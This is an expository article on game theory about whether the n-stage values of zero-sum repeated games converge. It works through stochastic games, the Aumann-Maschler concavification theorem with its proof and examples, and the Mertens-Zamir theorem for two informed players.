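# Convergence of finite-horizon values in long zero-sum repeated games with finitely many actions

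## The value of an n-stage game and the question of its limit

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a repeated game, the same two players play a series of such games, called stages. If there are n stages and the players care about the average payoff per stage, the repeated game has a value, v_n, which is the average that Player 1 can guarantee however Player 2 plays and that Player 2 can stop Player 1 from exceeding. The convergence problem is to determine whether v_n approaches a limit as n grows, what that limit is, and how quickly v_n approaches it. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) lists convergence and its rate among the natural questions about long games, along with whether a player has a single strategy that does well in all sufficiently long games. The values converge in several large families of games, but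 Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, showed that they can fail to converge even when every component of the game is finite.

### One game, played once and played often

The simplest zero-sum game is a table of numbers. Player 1 chooses a row, Player 2 chooses a column at the same moment, and Player 2 pays Player 1 the number where the two cross. Take the table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). If Player 2 can foresee the row, Player 1 gets nothing. If Player 1 tosses a fair coin between the rows, the expected payment is 1/2 whichever column Player 2 picks, and Player 2 can make sure it is no more than 1/2 by tossing a coin between the columns. A probability distribution over a player's choices is a mixed strategy, and the number 1/2 is the minimax value of the game, or its value for short. For a general table A, with mixed strategies x for Player 1 and y for Player 2,

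val(A) = max over x of min over y of Σ x_i A_ij y_j = min over y of max over x of Σ x_i A_ij y_j.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees the second equality for every finite table. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, interprets the value as the fair price for Player 1 to pay Player 2 for the right to play.

Suppose the players now repeat the same known table n times, each seeing the other's past moves. Player 1 can ignore past play and draw a row independently at each stage from an optimal mixed strategy x. The expected payoff at each stage is then at least val(A), whatever Player 2 has learned, and so is the average. Player 2 can likewise use an optimal y to keep the average at or below val(A). So v_n = val(A) for every n. Laraki and Sorin write in *Advances in Zero-Sum Dynamic Games* that repetition of a fixed zero-sum game "adds nothing". Games that are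 not zero-sum have sets of equilibrium payoffs instead of a single value, so they raise a different question. According to Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, part of that question is still open even for finite stochastic games.

The sequence v_n is therefore interesting only when the payoff table can change from stage to stage or when at least one player does not know which table is being used.

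### The general model and its two basic cases

The game has a finite set K of states, finite sets I and J of actions for the two players, and finite sets of signals. A lottery with known odds picks the initial state and a signal about it for each player. At stage m the players choose actions i_m and j_m, and Player 1 earns g(k_m, i_m, j_m), where k_m is the current state. A second lottery, whose odds depend on the state and the two actions, then picks the next state and a new signal for each player. Players know the rules and remember their own actions and signals, but learn nothing else. A signal may reveal the opponent's action, or the new state, or neither, and it need not reveal the payoff. Renault gives the example of traders who bargain over an asset whose final worth they will learn only when trading ends.

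In a stochastic game, a model Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, the state can change from stage to stage and both players always know it. The signal after each stage includes both actions and the new state. Each player has to weigh the current payoff against the effect of the current action on future states. Renault (2019) gives a small example in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*. In the starting state, Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and Player 2 chooses Left or Right. If they play Top and Left, the payoff is 0 and the state stays the same. If they play Top and Right, or Bottom and Left, the payoff is 1 and the game moves to an absorbing state, one that play never leaves, where the payoff is always 1. If they play Bottom and Right, the payoff is 0 and the game moves to an absorbing state where the payoff is always 0.

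In a game with incomplete information, the state is fixed, but at least one player does not know it. The players observe only each other's actions, which can reveal information about the state. Renault's 2018 entry also gives a two-state example of this. A fair coin selects state a or state b, and only Player 1 sees the result. The payoff table has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) in state a, and rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) in state b. If the game is played once, Player 1 should play Top in state a and Bottom in state b, which gives an expected payoff of 1/2 against either column. If Player 1 does this at the first stage of a long game, the row reveals the state, and Player 2 knows from then on which column always yields 0. Player 1 must therefore decide how much of the information to use, since acting on it can reveal the state to Player 2.

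Incomplete-information games of this kind go back to work on gradual disarmament that Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns did between 1965 and 1968 under contract to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Neither side in such a disarmament could be sure what a given agreement would be worth to it. Sorin recounts in *Reviews and Comments* that the firm Mathematica of Princeton prepared the resulting reports in 1966, 1967 and 1968. The first was titled *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*, and the 1968 volume included a study of the zero-sum case in which each stage may itself be a game of several moves. Other researchers cited the reports constantly, but copies were hard to find (Sorin got his from a colleague) until MIT Press published them as a book in 1995.

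### Why the values exist, and what "limit value" means

A player's strategy in the repeated game is a complete plan that specifies an action, or a lottery over actions, for every sequence of signals and actions the player might have seen. With finitely many states, actions and signals, only finitely many such sequences can occur in n stages, so each player has finitely many plans without lotteries. These plans form a table with Player 1's plans as rows, Player 2's as columns, and expected average payoffs as entries. The minimax theorem applies to this table, so v_n exists. The table has little use beyond this argument because it is so large. Even with a single state, two actions each and three stages, a player has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 possible situations in which to choose, and therefore 2^21 plans, which gives the table about two million rows and two million columns.

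By Kuhn's theorem, mixing over complete plans gives the same results as randomizing afresh at each stage, so we can describe strategies stage by stage below.

The n-stage game weights its stages equally. The discounted game has no last stage, and its stage m has weight λ(1−λ)^(m−1), where λ lies between 0 and 1. These weights add up to 1. The set of plans is now infinite, but distant stages have so little weight that Sion's more general minimax theorem still guarantees a value, v_λ. A small λ means that the players are patient. At λ = 0.01, the first stage has one per cent of the weight and the first hundred stages together have about 63 per cent, so one can think of 1/λ as the rough length of the game.

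The limit value is the limit of v_n as n goes to infinity, if it exists. Many authors, including Ziliotto, use the term asymptotic value and require v_n and v_λ to converge to the same limit. The limit is a function of the starting point, which is a known state in a stochastic game and a probability distribution p over states when the state is hidden. In the hidden case, a small change in p changes v_n by a small amount, with a bound that does not depend on n, so convergence at each p implies convergence uniformly in p. The limit value differs from the uniform value, which requires a single strategy to secure nearly the limit in all sufficiently long games. For the limit value, the strategy may depend on n.

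Vigeral (2013), in *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value*, describes an attractive reason to expect a limit. The n-stage game can be viewed as played over the time interval from 0 to 1, with the players acting only at times 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. As n grows, the gaps between these times shrink, and the game increasingly resembles one in continuous time. If that continuous-time game has a value, v_n should approach it. The same reasoning applies to the discounted game, except that each stage takes up a share of time equal to its weight. The argument is a heuristic, since one must still define the continuous-time game and show that it has a value.

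### The recursion

Nobody computes v_n from the giant table. The practical method works backwards from the last stage. Consider a stochastic game with n + 1 stages that starts in state k, and count total payoffs instead of averages. After the first stage the players face an n-stage game from some new state k′, worth n·v_n(k′) in total. The first stage is thus equivalent to a one-stage game in which each pair of actions earns its immediate payoff plus the expected worth of what follows:

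(n+1)·v_{n+1}(k) = val{ g(k,i,j) + Σ q(k′|k,i,j)·n·v_n(k′) },

where q(k′|k,i,j) is the probability of moving to k′. To see this, let Player 1 use an optimal mixed action in the one-stage game and then play optimally in the n-stage game that follows. This secures at least the right-hand side, and the same plan for Player 2 concedes no more.

In Renault's absorbing example, the one-stage game has rows (n·v_n, n+1) and (n+1, 0), because absorption at 1 in the first stage is worth 1 in each of the n + 1 stages. Its value gives v_{n+1} = 1/(2 − n·v_n/(n+1)). Starting from v_1 = 1/2, this recursion gives v_2 = 4/7, v_3 = 21/34, and v_10 of about 0.749. The discounted value of the same game is 1/(1+√λ), which tends to 1 as λ goes to 0. The finite-horizon values also tend to 1, but slowly.

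It pays to give the right-hand side of the recursion a name. The Shapley operator Ψ takes any function f on the states, read as the worth of arriving in each state, and returns the value of the one-stage game with that continuation payoff added:

Ψ(f)(k) = val{ g(k,i,j) + Σ q(k′|k,i,j)·f(k′) }.

With zero stages left there is nothing to collect, so the recursion starts from the function 0, and n applications of Ψ give the total value of n stages:

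n·v_n = Ψ^n(0).

Working with averages calls for a weighted version. Rosenberg and Sorin, in *An Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, write Φ(α, f) for the value of the one-stage game in which today's payoff has weight α and the future, valued by f, has weight 1 − α:

Φ(α, f)(k) = val{ α·g(k,i,j) + (1−α)·Σ q(k′|k,i,j)·f(k′) }.

For α > 0 this is only a rescaling, Φ(α, f) = α·Ψ((1−α)f/α). In an n-stage game today accounts for 1/n of the average and the remaining n − 1 stages for the rest, so

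v_n = Φ(1/n, v_{n−1}).

In a discounted game, what remains after today is a discounted game with the same λ. The same function therefore appears on both sides:

v_λ = Φ(λ, v_λ).

Hidden states fit the scheme once one changes what "state" means. When Player 1 alone knows the true state, the useful variable is the posterior, the probability distribution over the hidden state after updating on the observed moves. Let s^k(i) be the probability with which Player 1 plays row i in state k. Row i then appears with overall probability s̄(i) = Σ p^k·s^k(i), and after seeing it an observer who knows the strategy s assigns state k the probability p(i)^k = p^k·s^k(i)/s̄(i). The total value satisfies

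(n+1)·v_{n+1}(p) = max over s of min over t of { expected stage payoff + n·Σ s̄(i)·v_n(p(i)) },

with t the mixed action of Player 2. There is a subtlety here. Player 2 does not actually know s and so cannot compute the posterior during play. Rosenberg and Sorin point out that the values would be the same if someone announced it at every stage, which is why one may treat it as a publicly known state as far as v_n and v_λ are concerned.

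The coin-toss example illustrates the recursion. With probability p on state a, the one-stage value is v_1(p) = min(p, 1−p), which gives the 1/2 found earlier when p = 1/2. For two stages at p = 1/2, suppose Player 1 opens with the "right" row (Top in a, Bottom in b) with probability s; by symmetry, it is enough to use the same s in both states. The expected first-stage payoff is s/2 against either column. The posterior then puts probability s on the state that the row suggests, so the second stage has value min(s, 1−s). The sum s/2 + min(s, 1−s) is largest at s = 1/2, where it equals 3/4, and hence v_2(1/2) = 3/8. At s = 1/2, Player 2 learns nothing about the state from the first row. Player 1 does best to hide the information at first and use it at the last stage, when it no longer matters what Player 2 learns.

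With private signals on both sides, players also hold beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on. Laraki and Sorin explain how a construction by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir collects all these layers into one large space, on which a generalized Shapley operator acts. The recursive equations still hold, but the state space is infinite and complicated, even though the original game was finite.

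### Contraction

The operator Φ has a property on which many later arguments rely. Measure the distance between two functions f and h by ‖f−h‖, the largest gap between them at any state. Then

‖Φ(α, f) − Φ(α, h)‖ ≤ (1−α)·‖f−h‖.

The proof uses two facts about one-stage games. Raising the continuation payoff in some states cannot lower the value, and adding a constant c to the continuation payoff in every state raises the value by exactly (1−α)c. With d = ‖f−h‖, we have f ≤ h + d at every state, so Φ(α, f) ≤ Φ(α, h + d) = Φ(α, h) + (1−α)d. Exchanging f and h gives the opposite inequality. The same reasoning for Ψ, where the future has full weight, gives ‖Ψ(f) − Ψ(h)‖ ≤ ‖f−h‖, so Ψ is non-expansive, meaning that it never increases distances but may not shrink them.

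For a fixed λ > 0, the map Φ(λ, ·) is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks all distances by a constant factor below 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, such a map has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges to it from any starting point. The equation v_λ = Φ(λ, v_λ) therefore determines v_λ, the value of the discounted game.

The recursion v_n = Φ(1/n, v_{n−1}) applies a different map at every step, so a fixed-point argument for a single map does not apply directly to v_n. The fixed point of Φ(1/n, ·) is the discounted value at λ = 1/n. Step n multiplies the distance to this point by at most 1 − 1/n, but that factor tends to 1 and the point itself changes with n. If the players collected an additional final payoff f after the last stage, the average value would change by at most ‖f‖/n, because Ψ is non-expansive. The influence of the recursion's starting point therefore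 vanishes as n grows, but this does not stop v_n from drifting.

### Slow change is not convergence

How fast can it drift? Suppose that no stage payoff exceeds C in absolute value. Then ‖Ψ(0)‖ ≤ C, since Ψ(0) is just the value of a single stage. Because Ψ is non-expansive, applying it n times to both 0 and Ψ(0) cannot push them further apart:

‖(n+1)·v_{n+1} − n·v_n‖ = ‖Ψ^n(Ψ(0)) − Ψ^n(0)‖ ≤ ‖Ψ(0)‖ ≤ C.

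In words, one more stage changes the total value by at most C. To return to averages, write

(n+1)(v_{n+1} − v_n) = [(n+1)·v_{n+1} − n·v_n] − v_n.

The bracket is at most C in size and so is v_n, which gives

‖v_{n+1} − v_n‖ ≤ 2C/(n+1).

Some games attain this bound. Renault's tutorial gives a one-player game with payoffs 0 and 1 in which the best total is 3 over three stages and still 3 over four, so v_3 = 1 and v_4 = 3/4. Subtracting 1/2 from every payoff leaves the differences between values unchanged and reduces C to 1/2. The bound for n = 3 is then 1/4, which equals v_3 - v_4.

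Although this bound makes the steps shrink to zero, it does not force the values to converge, because the sum of 2C/(n+1) over all n is infinite. For example, successive terms of the sequence sin(log n) differ by at most 1/n, so the sequence satisfies the bound with C = 1. But it oscillates forever between values near 1 and values near −1, and each swing takes about 23 times as many stages as the one before. Neither the contraction property nor the bound excludes values that behave this way. Vigeral constructed a stochastic game with a continuum of actions in which Player 1 can guarantee 1 when the number of stages is an even power of ten, and Player 2 can guarantee −1 when it is an odd power.

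The bound still implies that the value changes by at most about 1.4C between n and 2n stages, so any oscillation has to happen on a logarithmic scale. It also lets one check convergence on a sparser set of horizons. If v_n converges along the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, then the whole sequence converges, because the 2k+1 steps between k² and (k+1)² change the value by a total of at most order C/k.

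The values v_n need not be monotone in n, so convergence cannot in general be proved from the fact that bounded monotone sequences converge. In Renault's one-player game, v_3 through v_7 are 1, 3/4, 4/5, 2/3 and 5/7, and the values keep alternating down and up as they approach their limit of 1/2. Monotonicity can also fail when one player knows the state and the players observe signals instead of each other's actions. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) cites a 1987 counterexample by Ehud Lehrer and later work by Yariv for this result.

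## One informed player: why the values converge to the concavification

If the state never changes and only Player 1 knows it, v_n always converges. Aumann and Maschler proved this in their disarmament reports and found a formula for the limit that uses only one-stage games. As the coin-toss example showed, Player 1's difficulty is that acting on the information reveals it. The proof uses the movement of Player 2's beliefs to measure both how much Player 1 gains from using the information and how much this reveals. It then shows that in a long game these beliefs can move only a little per stage on average.

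There are finitely many states k, and the prior p = (p^k) gives their probabilities. Each state has a payoff table G^k, and all the tables have the same size. As in the coin-toss example, only Player 1 learns the state, and both players see the moves. Let M be the largest absolute value of any entry in the tables.

If Player 1 played without regard to the state, the players would in effect be facing the average table G(p) = Σ p^k G^k. This is the non-revealing game, and u(p) is its value. The concavification Cav u is the smallest concave function lying on or above u. With two states, one can picture it as a string pulled tight over the graph of u. The Aumann-Maschler theorem states that v_n(p) converges to Cav u(p) for every prior p. Renault gives it with explicit bounds:

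Cav u(p) ≤ v_n(p) ≤ Cav u(p) + (M/√n)·Σ_k √(p^k(1−p^k)).

The lower bound holds for every n, so a fixed finite horizon can only help the informed player. The discounted values v_λ have the same limit.

### The lower bound: splitting the prior

Player 1 can always secure u(p) by ignoring the state and playing an optimal mixed action of G(p) at every stage. To secure more, Player 1 can let a private lottery depend on the state. Suppose we write the prior as an average of other beliefs, p = Σ_r w_r·q_r, with positive weights w_r that add up to 1. In state k, let Player 1 draw the label r with probability

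w_r·q_r^k / p^k.

For each k these numbers add up to 1, because Σ_r w_r·q_r^k = p^k. The overall probability of drawing r is Σ_k w_r·q_r^k = w_r. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state k given r is then (w_r·q_r^k)/w_r = q_r^k. An observer who sees the label therefore moves from the belief p to the belief q_r with probability w_r. This is the splitting lemma. Player 1 can produce any set of posteriors whose average is the prior, and no other set, since the posteriors from any lottery average to the prior.

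After drawing r, Player 1 ignores the state and plays an optimal mixed action of G(q_r) at every stage. Player 2's moves can depend only on past moves, which depend on the state only through r. Given r, the state therefore still has distribution q_r at every stage, and the expected stage payoff is at least u(q_r) whatever Player 2 does. Player 1 never has to announce r, so no stage is used for signalling, and the bound holds even if Player 2 learns r. The expected average payoff is thus at least Σ_r w_r·u(q_r). Maximizing this sum over all splittings of p gives Cav u(p), so v_n(p) ≥ Cav u(p) for every n.

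The same bound also follows from the concavity of v_n. Against any fixed strategy of Player 2, Player 1, who knows the state, can choose a best reply in each state separately. This earns Σ p^k·c^k, which is linear in p, where c^k is the best average payoff in state k. Player 2 picks the strategy that makes this payoff smallest, so v_n is a minimum of linear functions and hence concave. Since v_n is also nowhere below u, it is nowhere below Cav u.

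### Three games

How much Player 1 should reveal depends on the shape of u. Renault illustrates the possibilities with three two-state games. In the version below, p is the probability of state a, and Game 1 is the coin-toss example.

| | Rows in state a | Rows in state b | u(p) | Cav u(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1) | p(1−p) | 1/4 |
| Game 2 | (−1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, −1) | −p(1−p) | 0 |
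| Game 3 | (4, 0, 2), (4, 0, −2) | (0, 4, −2), (0, 4, 2) | min{4p, 4−4p, abs(4p−2)} | 1 |

In Game 1 the average table has rows (p, 0) and (0, 1−p). If Player 1 plays Top with probability 1−p, both columns yield p(1−p), and this is the value. The function p(1−p) is concave, so Cav u = u and Player 1 gains nothing by splitting. At the prior 1/2, Player 1 should play each row with probability 1/2 at every stage, whatever the state, and get 1/4 per stage. Playing the row that fits the state from the start would average only 1/(2n) over n stages.

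Game 2 has the same tables with the signs reversed. Here u(p) = −p(1−p), which is convex and equals 0 at both ends, so Cav u is 0 everywhere. Player 1 achieves this by playing Bottom in state a and Top in state b, which splits the belief to 0 or 1. This reveals the state at once but yields 0 at every stage, the largest number in either table, so v_n = 0 for every n. If Player 1 concealed the state, he could guarantee only −1/4 per stage at the prior 1/2.

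Neither concealing nor revealing the state works in Game 3. The average table has rows (4p, 4−4p, 4p−2) and (4p, 4−4p, 2−4p). The choice of row matters only if Player 2 plays Right, so Player 1 should pick the row whose last entry is not negative, and Player 2 then picks the column with the smallest entry in that row. This gives the formula for u in the table. Its graph is shaped like an M, rising from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1/4, falling to 0 at p = 1/2, rising to 1 at p = 3/4 and falling to 0 at p = 1. If Player 1 conceals the state at p = 1/2, Player 2 plays Right and the average payoff is 0. If Player 1 reveals it, Player 2 plays Middle in state a and Left in state b, and the payoff is again 0.

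But the string over the M runs flat at height 1 between the two peaks. To reach that height, Player 1 must split 1/2 into 3/4 and 1/4 with equal weights. By the splitting formula, the label "Top" has probability (1/2 · 3/4)/(1/2) = 3/4 in state a and (1/2 · 1/4)/(1/2) = 1/4 in state b. "Bottom" has the remaining probability in each state. Player 1 draws a label once and then plays the row it names for the rest of the game.

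After Top, Player 2 assigns probability 3/4 to state a, and the average table has rows (3, 1, 1) and (3, 1, −1). Player 1 plays the top row, so every column gives Player 1 an expected payoff of at least 1. Middle would yield 0 if the state were certainly a, but it yields 4 in state b, which has probability 1/4, so its expected payoff is 1. After Bottom, the rows are (1, 3, −1) and (1, 3, 1), and the bottom row again yields at least 1. Partial revelation therefore secures Player 1 a payoff of 1 per stage, while full revelation and full concealment both yield 0 in the long run.

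### The upper bound: a limited supply of belief changes

We still have to show that Player 1 cannot do much better than Cav u(p) over many stages. By the minimax theorem, we only need to find a reply to each strategy of Player 1 that keeps the average payoff low. We can therefore assume that Player 2 knows Player 1's strategy. After m stages, Player 2 can compute the posterior p_m from the moves so far, starting from p_0 = p, and then play an optimal mixed action of the average table G(p_m) at stage m + 1.

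The posteriors form a martingale, meaning that the expected value of p_{m+1}, given the history up to stage m, is p_m. This holds for anyone who learns about a fixed unknown quantity by Bayes' rule. If Player 2 expected to assign state a a higher probability at the next stage, the current probability should already be higher.

Now take a single stage. As before, s^k(i) is the probability of row i in state k and s̄(i) its overall probability, now taken after the given history. If Player 1 used the mixed action s̄ in every state, the expected payoff would be at most u(p_m), because Player 2 is playing optimally in G(p_m). Player 1 actually uses s^k in state k. Since no entry exceeds M in size, this can add at most

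M·Σ_k p_m^k·Σ_i |s^k(i) − s̄(i)|.

The double sum measures how strongly Player 1's action depends on the state, or in other words how much information Player 1 is using. Bayes' rule connects it to the posterior. After row i the new belief in state k is p_{m+1}^k = p_m^k·s^k(i)/s̄(i), and multiplying the change in belief by s̄(i) gives

s̄(i)·|p_{m+1}^k − p_m^k| = p_m^k·|s^k(i) − s̄(i)|.

Add this up over all rows and states. On the left is the expected change in the posterior, E‖p_{m+1} − p_m‖, where ‖·‖ here means the sum of the absolute changes over the states. On the right is the double sum from the payoff bound. The amount of information Player 1 uses in a stage is thus equal to the amount revealed, and

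expected payoff at stage m + 1 ≤ u(p_m) + M·E‖p_{m+1} − p_m‖,

with both expectations taken given the history.

We bound the first term using u(p_m) ≤ Cav u(p_m). Since Cav u is concave and E[p_m] = p, Jensen's inequality gives E[Cav u(p_m)] ≤ Cav u(p). So Player 1 cannot raise this term above Cav u(p), however they reveal information.

The second term is Player 1's extra gain, and what limits it is that probabilities stay between 0 and 1. For a martingale, successive changes are uncorrelated, so the expected squared changes add up without cross terms:

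Σ_{m=0}^{n−1} E[(p_{m+1}^k − p_m^k)²] = E[(p_n^k)²] − (p^k)² ≤ p^k(1−p^k).

The last step uses (p_n^k)² ≤ p_n^k, whose expectation is p^k. However long the game is, the total of the expected squared changes never exceeds p^k(1−p^k). The payoff bound involves absolute changes, not squared ones, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality converts one into the other:

(1/n)·Σ_{m=0}^{n−1} E|p_{m+1}^k − p_m^k| ≤ √( (1/n)·Σ_{m=0}^{n−1} E[(p_{m+1}^k − p_m^k)²] ) ≤ √(p^k(1−p^k)/n).

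Summing over the states and multiplying by M gives the upper bound in the theorem. Player 1 comes closest to this bound by revealing a little at every stage, changing Player 2's belief by an amount of order 1/√n each time. Even then, the average gain per stage is only of order 1/√n. A large revelation at one stage adds at most a constant to the total payoff, and so at most order 1/n to the average.

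For two equally likely states, the sum of the square roots equals 1, so the error is at most M/√n. In Game 1, M = 1, so v_n is within 0.01 of its limit when n ≥ 10,000. Game 1 converges faster than this bound requires, but for some other games the order 1/√n is exact.

With d states, the sum of the square roots can be as large as √(d−1), which makes the bound useless when there are more states than stages. Neyman (2012), in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games*, improved it by tracking entropy instead of squared changes. The entropy H(p) = −Σ p^k log p^k measures how uncertain Player 2 is about the state, and it is at most log d. On average it falls as Player 2 learns, and the total fall cannot exceed the initial amount. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, bounds the expected change in the posterior at each stage by √2 times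 the square root of the expected fall in entropy. Adding up over n stages gives a total change of at most √(2n·H(p)), and therefore

v_n(p) − Cav u(p) ≤ M·√(2·log d / n).

With 1,000 states and 10,000 stages, the older bound is about 0.32M and Neyman's is about 0.04M.

### What the argument depends on

Player 2 can use the reply in this proof only when Player 1's strategy is known, because computing the posterior requires it. For an unknown strategy, Aumann and Maschler used a different construction, based on payoffs instead of beliefs, which belongs to the analysis of the infinitely repeated game. *“Cav u” and the Dual Game* proves the limit theorem by Fenchel duality, which describes a concave function through the planes that touch its graph from above.

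The belief-based reply has the advantage of working even when there are no stage payoffs to average. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* treats infinite games in which changing finitely many moves does not change the payoff. Player 2 follows a nearly optimal strategy of the non-revealing game until the posterior has moved by a set amount, then switches to one suited to the new posterior. Because the posterior converges, Player 2 almost surely switches only finitely many times. The most Player 1 can guarantee is again Cav u(p), and a single revelation at the start secures it, although Player 2 may have no single strategy that holds Player 1 to that amount. In an n-stage game, however, the timing matters, as the two-stage version of Game 1 showed.

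The proof also assumes that Player 2 sees Player 1's moves. If Player 2 receives only a signal that depends on the moves, Player 1 may be able to use information without revealing it, and the equality at the centre of the proof no longer holds. Sorin explains in *Reviews and Comments* that Aumann and Maschler handled this case by redefining the non-revealing game so that Player 1 may act differently in different states, provided that the signals do not reveal the state. If u is the value of this redefined game, v_n still converges to Cav u, but the proof is much more intricate because information can leak in more ways.

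### Why the values decrease with the horizon

If one wants only to know that v_n converges, without identifying the limit, there is a shorter argument. Let Player 2 play an optimal strategy for n stages, then forget everything and play an optimal strategy for m further stages, starting again from the prior p. The state has not changed, so whatever Player 1 does in the second block amounts to some strategy in an m-stage game with prior p. Player 1's average there is at most v_m(p). Therefore

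(n+m)·v_{n+m}(p) ≤ n·v_n(p) + m·v_m(p).

Player 2 can hold the average payoff in a very long game to about v_n(p) by restarting an optimal n-stage strategy every n stages. No limit point of the sequence v_n(p) can therefore exceed any of its terms, so the sequence converges to its infimum. In a stochastic game, Player 2 cannot restart this way because the state may have changed by the end of the first block.

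The inequality gives v_{2n} ≤ v_n, but to compare v_{n+1} with v_n we need the recursion on posteriors. In this recursion, the stages after the first contribute n·Σ_i s̄(i)·v_n(p(i)) to the total, where p(i) is the posterior after row i. G^k(s^k, t) denotes the expected first-stage payoff in state k when Player 2 uses the mixed action t.

Suppose that v_n ≤ v_{n−1} has already been established. Split the future term by writing n·v_n as (n−1)·v_n + v_n, and replace the first part by (n−1)·v_{n−1}, which is at least as large. Since v_n is concave and the posteriors p(i) average to p, the second part satisfies Σ_i s̄(i)·v_n(p(i)) ≤ v_n(p). This gives

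(n+1)·v_{n+1}(p) ≤ max over s of min over t of { Σ_k p^k·G^k(s^k, t) + (n−1)·Σ_i s̄(i)·v_{n−1}(p(i)) } + v_n(p).

The max-min expression on the right is the recursion for n stages and equals n·v_n(p). The whole right-hand side is therefore (n+1)·v_n(p), so v_{n+1}(p) ≤ v_n(p). For n = 1, the term with v_{n−1} has coefficient 0, so the same calculation gives v_2 ≤ v_1 and starts the induction. The argument works because the moves are public and the players' continuation problem depends only on the posterior. When Player 2 receives private signals, Player 1 may not know what Player 2 has learned, and this recursion can no longer be used.

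In Game 1 at the prior 1/2, we found v_1 = 1/2 and v_2 = 3/8. For three stages, let Player 1 again open with the row that fits the state with probability s, which yields s/2 and a posterior of s. For s between 1/2 and 2/3, the recursion gives v_2(s) = (2−s)/4, so the total is s/2 + 2·(2−s)/4 = 1 for every s in that range. Larger values of s yield less. Hence v_3 = 1/3, and the sequence starts 1/2, 3/8, 1/3 and decreases to 1/4.

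In Game 3 with prior 1/2, v_n reaches its limit at n = 2. With one stage, Player 1 chooses Top in state a and Bottom in state b, and every column yields 2, so v_1 = 2. With two stages, Player 2 can open with Right and then answer Top with Middle and Bottom with Left. In state a, Player 1 then gets 2 followed by 0 if he opens with Top, and −2 followed by 4 if he opens with Bottom. In state b, he gets −2 followed by 4 from Top, and 2 followed by 0 from Bottom. The total is 2 in every case, an average of 1 per stage, so v_2 ≤ 1. Since v_n is at least Cav u(1/2) = 1 and never increases with n, v_n = 1 for every n ≥ 2.

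## Both players informed: the Mertens-Zamir theorem and its proof

When only Player 1 is informed, v_n decreases with n because Player 2 has nothing to reveal and can always restart from the same prior. If Player 2 also has private information, he reveals some of it in the first n stages and can no longer restart. When only Player 2 is informed, v_n increases with n, and when both players are informed, there is no reason to expect it to be monotone. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1971 that v_n still converges in this last case, and that its limit is the unique solution of a pair of equations.

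The state now has two parts, k and l, drawn independently from finite sets K and L with probabilities p and q. Player 1 learns only k and Player 2 learns only l. Each pair (k, l) has a finite payoff table G^{kl}. The table for the drawn pair applies at every stage, and both players see all the moves. M is again the largest absolute value of any entry. If neither player uses their private information, they face the average table G(p,q) = Σ p^k q^l G^{kl}, whose value is u(p,q).

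Player 1 can move Player 2's belief about k by splitting p, and Player 2 can move Player 1's belief about l by splitting q. We write Cav_p f for the concavification of f in p with q held fixed, and Vex_q f for the convexification of f in q with p held fixed. If only Player 1 had private information, the limit would be Cav_p u, and if only Player 2 did, it would be Vex_q u. Renault notes that Cav_p Vex_q u never exceeds Vex_q Cav_p u, but the two can differ. Applying both operations to u therefore does not determine the limit when both players have private information.

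### The two equations

The theorem states that v_n(p,q) converges, uniformly in p and q, to the only continuous function v that satisfies both

v = Vex_q max(u, v) and v = Cav_p min(u, v).

The discounted values v_λ converge to the same function as λ goes to 0.

At any pair of beliefs, Player 1 can either ignore k and collect u for a while or continue with a game worth v, and so can secure max(u, v). Player 2 can respond only by choosing which beliefs about l will arise, and these must average to q. By the Vex equation, v(p,q) is the lowest average of max(u, v) that Player 2 can reach this way. The Cav equation is the same condition with the roles exchanged. Player 2 can hold the payoff to min(u, v) at each pair of beliefs, and Player 1 chooses the splitting of p that maximizes the average of min(u, v).

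Together, the equations show which player has to reveal information. The value v is the convexification of max(u, v) in q. If v < u at some (p,q), then v lies strictly below max(u, v) there, so Player 2 must split q to reach v, and the split leads to beliefs at which v ≥ u. Similarly, where v > u, Player 1 must split p, which leads to beliefs at which v ≤ u. Where v = u, both players can conceal their information for now.

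If L has a single element, Player 2 has no private information and Vex_q is the identity. The Vex equation becomes v = max(u, v), so v ≥ u. Then min(u, v) = u, and the Cav equation reduces to v = Cav_p u, the Aumann-Maschler formula.

### Treating the posteriors as public

The proof treats the posteriors as publicly known, as in the one-sided recursion. To justify this with two informed players, we have to show that v_n would not change if someone announced both posteriors after every stage.

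Consider a game of n + 1 stages. At the first stage, Player 1 uses the mixed action x^k in state k, and Player 2 uses y^l in state l. Let x̄(i) and ȳ(j) be the overall probabilities of row i and column j, and let p(i) and q(j) be the posteriors that follow them. Player 1's move depends only on k and Player 2's only on l, so k and l remain independent after the stage. The players then face an n-stage game at (p(i), q(j)). Write

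F(x,y) = expected first-stage payoff + n·Σ x̄(i)·ȳ(j)·v_n(p(i), q(j)).

Suppose that Player 1 knows Player 2's strategy. Player 1 can choose the best x against y, compute q(j) after seeing column j, and continue with an optimal strategy for the n-stage game at (p(i), q(j)). This earns a total of at least max over x of F(x,y). By the minimax theorem, knowing the opponent's strategy in advance does not change the value of the game, so (n+1)·v_{n+1} is at least the minimum of this amount over y. The same reasoning for Player 2 gives an upper bound. Since a max-min never exceeds the corresponding min-max,

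min_y max_x F ≤ (n+1)·v_{n+1} ≤ max_x min_y F ≤ min_y max_x F.

The first and last terms are the same, so all four are equal. Therefore (n+1)·v_{n+1} is the value of a one-stage game after which both players learn both posteriors, and repeating the argument for the later stages covers the whole game. Because the sets of states and actions are finite, the table of complete plans is finite, so the minimax theorem applies, and the maxima and minima of F exist.

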